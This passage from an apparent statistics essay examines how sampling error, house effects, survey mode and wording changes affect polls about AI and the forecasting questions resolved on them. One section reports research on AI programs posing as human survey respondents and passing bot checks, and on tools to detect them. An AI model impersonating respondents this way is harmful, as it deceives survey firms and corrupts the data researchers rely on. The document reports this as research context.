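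Other questions show changes in opinion about technology much more clearly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Even if Gallup had interviewed only 500 workers each year, with a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on that change would be about 6.4 points. People can worry about a technology for years without calling it the country's biggest problem, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs", which is a separate category.

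### Metaculus' question for January 2028

Forecasters nevertheless expect the share to rise well above 0.5%. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology...* asks for the figure in January 2028. The estimate rose from 11.7% with 96 forecasters to 19.3% with 136. One reason forecasters gave for a low number was that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years.

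Even the lower figure would put technology among the largest worries Gallup records. In September 2026, 13% named the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Some problems do rise that fast. In Gallup's table, the war in the Middle East rose from an asterisk in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April.

When 11.7% of respondents give an answer, a poll of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and rounding hardly matters. The categories are a larger source of uncertainty. Gallup had no separate category for AI as of September 2026, but it could add one, and it splits and merges answers. For example, its July counts list Medicare and care for the elderly separately, but its published table combines them.

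Under the rules of Manifold's market on the 2025 survey question, if Gallup added an "AI" category, the resolver would add the AI and technology shares if no respondent was in both, and take the larger one if overlap could not be ruled out. People can name several problems and Gallup's table gives only a total for each, so a resolver working from the table could almost never rule out overlap. Suppose 6% named AI and 5% named technology. The rule would give 6%, a simple sum would give 11%, and the share of people who named at least one would be somewhere between. The phrase "AI or advancement of computers/technology" in Metaculus' title describes that last share, which the table would not contain. The rule's result could be up to five points below it, about twice the margin of error.

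### When a rare answer becomes informative

If the true share starts at 0.4%, it has to reach about 1% for a comparison of two four-month averages to show the rise 80% of the time. Chance alone would almost never push the four-month average past a threshold of 2%, which is 11 to 13 standard errors above 0.4%. The value given to an asterisk wouldn't affect the result either, because four asterisks add up to at most 2.0% and the four months must total 8% to reach the threshold.

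This source can't reliably show whether the share has gone from 0.4% to 0.6%, however many forecasters answer the question. The weighted counts help with smaller changes because they replace an asterisk with a number such as 3 in 1,200. Averaging a full year of polls also helps. With twelve polls of 1,000 on each side and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for a change in a share near 0.5% falls to about 0.2 points, roughly the size of the possible rise in the readings since 2024.

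## The polling record: how far real errors exceed the stated margin

A poll's stated margin of error is calculated as if the pollster could reach everybody, got an answer from each person picked and asked a question that nobody misunderstood. No real pollster can do this, so the stated margin is only the least error to expect. *Total survey error* is the full difference between a poll's result and the true value. Besides sampling, Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists three sources of it: people the pollster had no chance of picking, groups that tend to decline, and respondents who misread a question or misreport their views. Total error can be measured only against a known true value, and election results are one of the few available.

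### Election polls against election results

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 American state-level elections, held between 1998 and 2014, with the election results. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in the Republican share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice the standard error that most stated margins imply.

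| Office | Typical error | Typical error from sampling alone | Polls with the result inside the 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% |
| President (state polls) | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% |

Late changes in voters' preferences explain little of the error beyond the stated margin, because polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as polls taken a week before.

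A newer and larger collection of polls gives a similar result. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 with certified results. About 23% missed the lead by more than the theoretical margin, while sampling error alone would produce 5%. The margin on the lead would have had to be about 13 points instead of 7 to cover 95% of the polls.

Some of this doubling comes from weighting that pollsters left out of their margins. Both studies measured errors against the formula for a simple random sample, which most pollsters in the first study had also used for their published margins. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that weighting should raise the standard errors of some leading polls by 30%. For a poll of 800 people, that increases the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.3, so a typical error of 3.5 points is about one and a half times the standard error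 instead of twice. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Annenberg include the design effect in their margins, so one and a half is the fairer multiple for their polls on AI.

### The error that polls share

If every poll had its own independent error, averaging enough of them would remove it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tested this with a model that splits each result into three parts:

poll result = election result + error shared by all polls of that election + the poll's own error

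Each poll's own error has variance p(1 − p)/n + τ², where the first term is the sampling variance and τ² covers whatever else makes polls of the same race differ, including weighting and each pollster's habits. The error shared by polls of the same race averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. One likely reason for this shared error is that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar guesses about who will vote.

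Shared error limits how much averaging polls helps. Suppose one poll's typical error is 3.5 points, including 2 points shared with other polls. The independent part is √(3.5² − 2²), or about 2.9 points. Averaging ten polls cuts the independent part to 0.9 points but leaves the shared part at 2, so the average is still off by about 2.2 points.

The 2024 presidential polls show a shared error with little else mixed in. For the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, checked 611 poll results from the campaign's final two weeks. These missed the lead by 3.3 points on average, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. National presidential polls missed by 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 points that sampling alone would produce on average in a poll of 1,000 people. But sampling errors would fall on both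 sides of the true lead. In the last three days, the average miss and the average lean towards the Democrats were both 2.5 points, which is possible only if practically every poll leaned that way. The average of 36 independent polls of 1,000 people should land within about a point of the true lead.

Close agreement between polls is weak evidence that they are right. Pasek and colleagues found no sign that pollsters had adjusted their numbers to match each other, and attributed the agreement to weighting on similar political variables. Most choices of method, including how a pollster found respondents, had little to do with accuracy.

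Some sets of polls don't need a doubled margin. In 2024, more than nine in ten polls in the seven competitive states came within their margin of error, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024). That is about the share expected from the stated margin, even though these polls' errors also tended to fall in the same direction.

A question writer who cares about change has more reason for optimism. As Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, a shared error that stays constant cancels when one poll is subtracted from another. Whether it does stay constant is another matter. Pasek and colleagues give the average lean of national presidential polls, with a plus sign where the polls flattered the Democrat:

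| 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 | +1.4 | −0.1 | −3.0 | +1.0 | +3.7 | +2.5 |

The lean typically changed by 3.1 points on the lead from one election to the next (again a root mean square), or about 1.5 points on one candidate's share. Sampling error can't explain much of this change, because each figure averages many polls.

Individual pollsters also have their own leans, called *house effects*. Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, probably because they tend to publish Republican-friendly numbers in most years and other polls leaned Democratic that year. Pasek and colleagues found no such advantage in 2022, when polls as a whole had no Democratic lean. A house effect can therefore look like skill in years when it happens to bring a pollster closer to the result.

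### Attitude questions have no election day

Nobody will ever count how many Americans are "more concerned than excited" about AI, so a poll on that question could be five points off for years without anyone noticing. Pollsters who get an election wrong find out within days and can change their methods. Attitude polls of all adults do, however, avoid the hardest part of election polling, which is guessing who will vote.

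Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us About the Accuracy of Issue Polling* (2021) estimated how much an election-sized error would affect polls on issues. Pew weighted its own 2020 surveys in two ways. One version matched Joe Biden's actual 4.4-point lead among voters and had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans among non-voters. The other had a 12-point Biden lead, the largest in any major national poll near the end of the campaign, and a 10-point Democratic advantage among non-voters. Across 48 questions on issues such as immigration and climate, the results differed by less than one point on average and by three points at most. Even a sample tilted this far toward one party changes issue results little, because many people disagree with their own party on any given issue.

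That is reassuring about political balance, but Pew assumed that the Trump and Biden voters in its panel were typical of Trump and Biden voters generally. The simulation also leaves out error related to the poll's subject, which for AI could matter more than party. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. If a sample had ten points too many heavy users and ten points too few non-users, it would understate the negative share by 0.10 × (54 − 29), or 2.5 points. Weighting by age and education would correct part of that error, but no one can check how much.

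### Five series on attitudes to AI

Without a true answer to check polls against, the next best test is whether separate organisations find the same change. Five organisations have asked Americans a broad question about AI at least twice since spring 2025.

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. The share "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, when the question included a longer description of AI, and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. Bentley-Gallup and Quinnipiac University (2026) ask about harm and good, Annenberg about AI's effect on the United States over ten years, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) about whether AI will make society better or worse over twenty years. The table gives each poll's two latest readings, with the number of interviews and the margin in brackets. Pew's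 2025 sample size comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Series and answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, more concerned than excited | 50%, June 2025 (5,023; about ±1.5) | 52%, June 2026 (3,488; ±1.8) | +2 | about ±2.3 |
| Bentley-Gallup, more harm than good | 31%, May 2025 (3,007; ±2.8) | 39%, 2026 (3,270; about ±2.7) | +8 | about ±3.9 |
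| Quinnipiac University, more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 (1,397; ±3.3) | +11 | about ±4.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, negative effect on the US | 41.9%, February–March 2026 (1,330; ±3.5) | 39.5%, June–July 2026 (1,320; ±3.5) | −2.4 | ±4.8 |
| NORC, will make society worse | 51%, August 2025 (1,121; about ±3.6) | 54%, November 2025 (1,090; about ±3.6) | +3 | about ±5.1 |

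The margins marked "about" are estimates based on the assumptions that Pew's weighting reduced precision as much in 2025 as in 2026, that Quinnipiac's 2025 poll was as precise as its 2026 one, and that NORC's design effect was 1.5.

The three series that compare 2025 with 2026 all moved in the same direction, but Gallup's rise was six points larger than Pew's. The margin on that difference is about 4.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Over a longer period, Gallup's "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% and then came back up, while Pew's figure hardly moved. Gallup's series alone would suggest that Americans had warmed to AI and then cooled again, whereas Pew's would suggest that their views had settled by 2023.

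Pew and Gallup do agree that young adults have become more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a year. In Gallup's polling, the share of the same age group answering "more harm" rose from 36% to 47%.

Part of Quinnipiac's eleven-point rise in the "more harm" share came from more respondents giving an opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. Among those who did answer, the "more harm" share rose eight points, from 54% to 62%.

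NORC described views as stable between August and November, which fits its sample sizes. It also reported that the share of women expecting society to get worse rose from 51% to 59%. That eight-point rise barely exceeds the margin on the change, which is about seven points with about 550 women in each wave. NORC tested more than a dozen subgroups, and the changes in one or two could easily exceed their margins by chance.

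Annenberg's two waves are the only pair here in which the pollster interviewed mostly the same people, 1,241 of them. Tracking each person's answers narrows the interval around the change by about a quarter. With or without this tracking, opinion of AI's overall effect stayed flat, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. A question about whether Americans are "turning against AI" would have resolved no on the first item and yes on the second.

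House effects must contribute to these gaps, but nobody can isolate them, because no two of the five organisations ask the same question. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found 65% of respondents opposed to an AI data centre in their community, while Annenberg found 49% opposed to new data centres. Annenberg also offered a "neither" option, which 30% chose.

Outside the United States the trend may differ again. Stanford HAI cites Ipsos surveys in which the share of people across some 30 countries who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The set of countries has changed over the years, which makes that rise hard to interpret.

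### Two Gallup answers about what people know

Suppose a question asks whether at least 70% of Americans will call themselves knowledgeable about AI in 2026, "according to Gallup". It would resolve YES on the Bentley-Gallup study, in which 70% call themselves "somewhat or extremely" knowledgeable. It would resolve NO on Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June web survey of 3,152 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 68% call themselves "very" or "somewhat" knowledgeable.

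The two levels are statistically indistinguishable, and because the questions are worded differently, they may not measure quite the same thing. Bentley-Gallup's share is up six points from 64% in 2024, and the other is up eight points from 60% in 2025, so a question that required a rise of seven points would also resolve differently depending on the poll.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a third possibility. In it, 45% said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. Even "Gallup's poll on AI knowledge" could mean either of two polls, so the criteria have to name the study, the wording, the answers to add together and the baseline year.

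### Opt-in samples and programs that answer surveys

All five organisations in the table recruit people at random, by dialling telephone numbers or sampling households. An *opt-in* poll draws on people who signed up themselves, often through advertisements or sites that pay for completed surveys. The question on AI's benefits and drawbacks resolves on polls by YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel. According to Pew Research Center, errors in opt-in samples may be twice as large on average as in random ones.

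The 2024 election polls don't show that gap: opt-in polls did about as well as the rest. But election pollsters can weight their samples by past vote, which predicts the next vote very well. No comparable predictor exists for opinions of AI, so I would not apply the 2024 result to polls about AI.

Paid opt-in surveys attract people who make up their answers, and since 2025 researchers have debated whether AI programs do the same. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an AI program posing as a respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the checks that survey firms use to catch bots and inattentive people. This result shows that such a program can get through a survey, but not how many do.

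A 2026 preprint by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and colleagues tried to count online survey responses that didn't come from humans. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Gordon thinks the flagged answers came from older scripted bots because they were poor and inconsistent, unlike those of current chatbots. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and none of the 124 completed by humans.

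Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain in turn that Westwood withheld the code for the original experiment. Their stronger point is that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable identity for months in a panel that tracks its members' devices and past answers. They also distinguish programs that act alone from people who use a chatbot to help write an answer, which is a different and probably more common problem. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in paid survey-taking, in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English.

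The damage to a forecasting question depends on how many false respondents there are and how they answer. Take a poll with three answer options in which 10% of real people choose "more good than harm". If 1% of respondents are false and click at random, the share rises by 0.2 points. If they all choose "more good", it rises by 0.9. At Mechanical Turk's 16%, random clicking alone adds 3.7 points, enough to cross many thresholds. A steady level of false answers mostly cancels out when two polls are compared, so the danger for a yearly question is a sudden increase. Present evidence suggests this risk is small for random panels and established opt-in firms, though the programs are improving fast and the one large count comes from an interested party.

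### How far from the baseline to put a threshold

A question about whether a figure will rise in the same pollster's next survey needs room for sampling error in both polls and for drift in the other errors. The election record suggests about 1.5 points for the drift, which combines with the sampling errors as a third independent part:

standard error of the change = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 1.5²)

| Stated margin of each poll | Margin on the change, sampling only | Margin on the change, with drift |
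|---|---|---|
| ±1.8 | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| ±2.8 | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| ±3.5 | 4.9 points | 5.8 points |

Drift matters most for the largest polls, because interviewing more people doesn't reduce it. A workable rule is to set the threshold away from the baseline by at least twice one poll's stated margin or four points, whichever is larger. In the table of five series, the changes in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's are large enough to meet this rule, but those in Pew's, Annenberg's and NORC's are not. The rise in opposition to data centres also meets it.

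A claim about the level of opinion needs a different allowance from a claim about change, because a constant error cancels only when measuring change. A reasonable allowance is one and a half times the stated margin if that margin includes the design effect, and twice the margin if it doesn't. At one and a half times its 3.3-point margin, Quinnipiac's 55% becomes a range of about 50% to 60%, so "most Americans expect more harm than good" is only just safe, even with Quinnipiac's wording.

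The rule rests on thin evidence. The 1.5 points come from six changes between American presidential elections, four years apart, during which the pollsters and their methods also changed. A yearly series with a fixed method probably drifts less, but it could drift more if the kind of people who agree to surveys changes in ways connected with AI. In a discussion under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a reader objected to treating the doubling as a general principle because bias doesn't shrink as samples grow. Andrew Gelman, one of the four authors who found that errors were twice the stated size, agreed that doing so is "problematic". The rule has a four-point floor for the same reason.

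The floor is too high for answers that only a tenth of people give, and there is no election record from which to work out the right one. The rule also doesn't account for changes in a pollster's wording or interviewing method, which can move a result by more than any of these margins.

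## Experiments on survey mode and wording: when the measure changes and opinion does not

Switching from telephone calls to web questionnaires, or rewording a question, can move a published poll result by ten points without anybody changing their mind. Survey researchers call a difference caused by the interview method a *mode effect*. They measure it by randomly assigning people to one method or the other, or by running the old and new methods side by side in a *bridge survey*.

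### Why people answer an interviewer and a screen differently

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web*, published in May 2015, reports an experiment from the summer of 2014 that randomly assigned members of Pew's online panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web. Interviewers telephoned 1,494 members, and another 1,509 filled in the web questionnaire. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 points on average and by 18 at most.

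The average is a little inflated. For each question, Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the widest gap, whichever gave the larger difference. Sampling error would also have produced an average gap of up to about 1.8 points between two groups of this size with identical opinions, assuming a design effect of 1.5. But eight of the 60 gaps were ten points or more, which sampling error can't explain.

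| Answer | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Lacked money for food at some point in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Use the internet constantly (daily users only) | 28% | 36% |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50% | 51% |

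Most of the large gaps fit *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression or avoid an awkward moment. People talking to an interviewer reported being happier with their families and less often short of money, and they rated politicians less harshly. Pew couldn't check which answers were truer, but it notes that questionnaires people filled in themselves were generally more accurate in earlier research where the true value was known.

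The order of the answer options also affects responses. Pew Research Center explained in 2019 that people without a strong opinion tend to pick the last option when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because it is the easiest to remember, and the first option when they see the list on a screen.

A third cause is how easily people can avoid giving an opinion. On the phone they can say they don't know even if the interviewer never offers that answer, but on a web page without a "don't know" button they have to skip the question, and few do. If the page has such a button, web respondents can give fewer opinions than phone respondents. In the 2014 test, web respondents saw an option for "never heard of" or "not sure", and 40% gave no rating of Senator Harry Reid, compared with 31% on the phone.

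This could easily affect polls about AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 telephone poll, 55% answered "more harm" and 11% gave no opinion. Suppose Quinnipiac moved to a web questionnaire with no "don't know" option, the share giving no opinion fell to 1%, and the extra answers split in the same proportions as the rest. The "more harm" share would rise to about 61%, and a question with a 60% threshold would resolve YES.

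Surveys about technology use have a further problem when they run on the internet. Pew traced the eight-point gap in reported constant internet use between its web and phone groups to two causes. First, heavy users were more likely to complete the web version, since 40% of the web group had earlier reported using social media several times a day, compared with 30% of the phone group. Second, both heavy and light users were five points more likely to report constant use on the web than on the phone. Surveys of how many people use AI probably face both problems.

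A mode effect can also differ between groups. Among white respondents, 37% said on the web that black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 50% on the phone. Among black respondents, the share was higher on the web (86%) than on the phone (71%). Applying a single correction to everyone would move the estimate for one of these groups in the wrong direction.

### How Pew carried its trends from phone to web

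Between 2009 and 2014, a little under two-thirds of Americans told Pew's telephone interviewers that gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination. Pew then ran a randomised test in which it asked half the respondents online and half by telephone. The share was 48% online and 62% by telephone, so opinion had hardly moved. A forecasting question on whether the share would fall below 55% would still have resolved YES if it had used the online result.

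In September 2019 Pew Research Center ran a telephone survey at about the same time as an online survey of nearly 10,000 people, to see how its older trends on political values would carry over.

| Answer, September 2019 | Phone | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | 55% | 56% |
| Good diplomacy is the best way to ensure peace | 62% | 73% |
| Newcomers threaten American customs and values | 33% | 41% |
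| The economic system unfairly favours powerful interests | 60% | 70% |

The question about the economic system shows how a change of survey mode can reverse an apparent trend. By phone, the share who called the system unfair fell from 65% in the summer of 2017 to 60% in 2019. Comparing the 2017 phone result with the 2019 online result would have shown a rise from 65% to 70%.

On the peace question, the gap between phone and online results came mostly from people who didn't choose either option. By phone, 10% said they didn't know or volunteered "both" or "neither", while only 1% declined to answer online. About the same share preferred military strength in both modes. On the newcomers question, Republicans accounted for most of the gap. Among them, 67% saw a threat online and 54% by phone, compared with 20% and 15% of Democrats. Pew had several years of data in both modes for these two questions,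 and the phone and online results moved in parallel.

In the 2014 test, phone and web respondents gave mostly similar answers about religion. The share who attended services at least weekly was 32% by phone and 31% on the web, and the two groups were equally likely to have no religion. The one clear gap was in people who seldom or never attended, at 36% by phone and 43% on the web. Greg Smith, who works on Pew's religion surveys, told Christianity Today that phone and online answers drifted apart over the following years, even with identical wording. Pew Research Center (2021) reported that Americans attend services less often than its telephone polls had suggested.

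Some of that drift came from who was in the online panel. According to Religion Unplugged's *Polls apart*, Pew also ran a survey that invited people by post and let them answer on paper or online. Its response rate was 29%, about 20 points higher than that of the phone polls or the panel. Like the panel's, its early results indicated that phone polls had overstated attendance, but they also suggested that the panel had too many people with no religion. Comparing only the phone polls and the panel would have confused a mode effect with a difference in who took part.

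Pew's 2019 explanation gives three ways of treating an old trend after a change of mode:

- It breaks the trend, dropping the earlier results, when an experiment or past research gives strong reason to think that the mode changes the answers and the new ones contain less error.
- It adds the new result to the old trend but marks the change with a dotted line and a note. Pew made this its default for the first several years.
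- It adds the new result with no more than a footnote, once several years of online data show that the change made little difference.

If Pew breaks the trend, a question about whether a share will be "higher than last year" may have no baseline, because there is no published figure for last year that Pew would stand behind. If Pew uses a dotted line instead, both figures are published and a resolver will probably compare them, even though Pew has warned readers to be careful.

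Trials of a new survey mode can help a resolver judge whether a change is real. In 2021, 21% of American adults told Pew's telephone interviewers that they used TikTok, and in 2023, 33% said so on paper or online. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Pew had tested alternatives to the phone in 2019 and 2021, and the results made it unlikely that the change of mode explained the whole 12-point rise. Pew therefore treated part of the rise as real but did not estimate how much, so a question with a threshold of 30% would still have been hard to settle.

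### Gallup's decision to stay on the phone

Since 2021 Gallup has run parallel phone and web versions of its monthly surveys, which include the "most important problem" question. The tests confirmed that moving to the web could shift many of its long-running measures, so Gallup kept the surveys on the phone.

In January 2024 Gallup ended its own telephone interviewing and handed the work to an outside company, ReconMR. To look for house effects, it had run each survey twice in July, September and November 2023, once from its own call centre and once from ReconMR's. Most results showed no statistically significant difference, and the remaining gaps shrank over the three months as the two call centres aligned their procedures.

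That is reassuring only about large effects. If each survey had about 1,000 interviews, the margin of error on the difference between them was about 5 points in any one month for a common answer, and about 3 points for the three months combined. Some of the shrinking was probably regression to the mean. Gallup also reserved the right to suppress a result, or to publish it without the earlier figures, if it suspected a house effect. A question that depends on one month's Gallup reading therefore has a small chance of having no reading to resolve on.

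The sample can change even when the survey mode stays the same. The blog post *Survey Statistics* gives the response rate for Gallup's monthly surveys as 28% in 1997 and 7% in 2017. If the people who answer the phone differ more and more from those who don't, the series can drift without any change in method. Gallup accepted this risk to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

### The end of Gallup's approval ratings

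On February 11, 2026, Gallup announced that it would stop publishing presidential approval ratings. Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the decision as a change in the focus of Gallup's public research. In Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows*, the pollster Charles Franklin counts 2,846 Gallup approval polls between August 1937 and December 2025. By January 20, three weeks before the announcement, Franklin had noticed that the usual monthly update was missing and assumed that it was late.

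In 2025, 172 forecasters answered the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will U.S. President Donald Trump's approval rating be greater than 45%* (2025), which resolved on Gallup's figure before the series ended. Manifold's *Trump's approval higher than Nixon's during which months of his second term?* ran into 2026. Under its rules, both presidents' ratings come from Gallup, and any month without Gallup data resolves as "N/A". Traders at one point put the chance that Trump's rating would be higher at 86% for January 2026 and at 90% or more for the months after that. All of those months should resolve as "N/A" because there is no Gallup data for them.

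The clause worked, but it was cruder than necessary. Other pollsters ask the same question in the same words. In *Gallup ends its presidential tracking poll* (CNN), Agiesta counts 134 high-quality approval polls by other organisations since Trump's second term began. Their average was 39% in February 2026, compared with Gallup's final 36% in December. The figures are from different months, but a gap of that size is enough to decide a question with a 38% threshold.

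A better rule for a question about the level of approval would have had three parts:

1. The question resolves on Gallup's reading for the month if Gallup publishes it by the end of the following month.
2. Otherwise, it resolves on a named average of other polls, minus the average gap between that average and Gallup's figure over the last twelve months in which both exist.
3. If the adjusted figure is within two points of the threshold, the question is annulled.

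The deadline deals with the three weeks of uncertainty, and the adjustment keeps a change of pollster from looking like a change of opinion. The historical figures for Nixon are Gallup's, so the rule would need to compare them with the adjusted average. Judging by the traders' 90%, few of those months would probably have been close.

If a question has no rule for replacing a discontinued source, the organisers have to make one up afterwards. Good Judgment Open's *What will the president's approval rating be as of 20 July 2025* relied on the polling average at FiveThirtyEight, which ABC shut down in March 2025. On March 6 the organisers wrote that they would void the question if the page stopped updating and they found no "methodologically consistent alternative". Four days later they switched to Nate Silver's average. The choice was sensible, but for those four days forecasters couldn't know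 whether their forecasts would count.

### Michigan's consumer survey

The University of Michigan publishes a monthly Index of Consumer Sentiment, which measures how Americans feel about their finances and the economy. Its telephone interviews had become very expensive. Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, reports that each completed interview took more than 90 dialled numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time. The university switched to web interviews gradually, using them for a quarter of the sample in April 2024, half in May, three-quarters in June and all of it from July.

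The survey team had prepared unusually well, running a web version every month since 2017 alongside the official phone version. The two indexes had a correlation of 0.97, which means they rose and fell together. The correlation does not show whether they were at the same level, because subtracting ten points from every web result would leave it unchanged.

The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated that the switch had lowered the index by 8.9 points, according to Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024). Morning Consult, which sells a competing index, reports that they compared phone and web respondents interviewed during the three months of overlap, then checked the adjusted index against Morning Consult's own. The university's analysis put the effect at 6.6 points, according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024). Both estimates are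 larger than the 4.8-point monthly change that the University of Michigan said in 2026 was needed for statistical significance.

Cummings and Tedeschi wanted the university to adjust the index, but Hsu, who directs the survey, declined. The University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024) calls the differences minor and argues that no single adjustment would suit every question and user. The university published the individual responses, labeled by survey mode, so that researchers could make their own adjustments.

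Both sides agree that the trend is intact, which may be enough for somebody following the economy but is much less useful for a forecasting question with a fixed threshold. The gradual transition spread the shift over time, at roughly two points a month, too little to stand out from the usual noise, but a comparison of March with July 2024 includes the whole shift. A question written in March about whether sentiment would fall five points by July would have had a good chance of resolving YES even in a steady economy.

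In May 2026 the index fell to 44.8, below the previous record low of 50.0 from June 2022, but the 50.0 came from phone interviews. *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) gives 46.3 for June 2022 in the parallel web data. By that measure, May 2026 was still the lowest reading, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.2. The 1.5-point margin is well within sampling error, so sentiment was about equally low in the two months. The index was 49.5 in June 2026, so a question about whether it would be below its June 2022 level resolves YES on the published series and NO on the web data.

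Switching from phone to web interviewing can break a trend even if the web sample is more accurate, which it may well be. From 2015 to early 2024, the share of phone respondents from consistently Democratic counties exceeded the share from consistently Republican counties by an average of 22 points, compared with 8 to 10 points in the population. With web interviewing, the difference is less than 10 points.

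### The Census Bureau's question about AI

The clearest case in AI is a change of wording in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a large sample of American businesses about their activity every two weeks. From September 2023 the survey asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions".

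The old wording left out many uses of AI, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements or sort invoices could truthfully answer no. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, gives the figures for the months just before and after the change, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also gives the later figure.

| Survey date | AI use that counts | Businesses using AI |
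|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | In producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | In producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | In any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | In any business function | 19.8% |

The share rose 7.3 points in two months. It had risen 3.9 points in the year to September, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve. At that pace, two months of real growth would add about 0.7 points, which leaves more than 6 points to be explained by the wording. Sampling error explains little of the rise, because with some 20,000 responses per survey, the margin of error on the change is about one point even with a design effect of 2.

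Suppose someone had asked in summer 2025 whether the survey would show at least 15% of businesses using AI by the end of the year. With the old wording, the figure would have been about 11% and the question would have resolved NO. With the new wording, the published figure was about 18%, so the question would have resolved YES, wrongly suggesting a dramatic acceleration in AI use.

No single factor converts one series into the other. Allen found that the new wording raised the figure for professional services by 10.6 points, or 47%, and for manufacturing by 7.5 points, or 159%. European data are no better as a guide. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applied the European pattern to the American figure for early 2025 and got 34%, twice what the new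 question found. The bank's economists attribute much of the remaining difference to format, since the European survey lists eight specific AI technologies and the American one asks a single general question.

The old figures also misled researchers outside forecasting. Surveys of workers suggested that 35% to 40% used AI at work, while the business survey showed 5% to 7%, and several early papers concluded that companies were slow to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed economists think the narrow question caused most of the gap.

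Even with the new wording, the measured share of firms using AI depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Allen reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found an employment-weighted figure of 78%. A question about "the share of businesses using AI" could resolve anywhere from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey and weighting.

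### What a bridge survey can and cannot repair

A bridge survey measures the gap between two methods so that it can be subtracted from later results. But the gap is an estimate, so comparing a new-method result with an old-method baseline includes sampling error from four polls: the baseline, the new poll and the two halves of the bridge. For polls of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5, this raises the margin of error on a change near 50% from 5.4 points to 7.6. Averaging four bridge surveys reduces it to 6.0.

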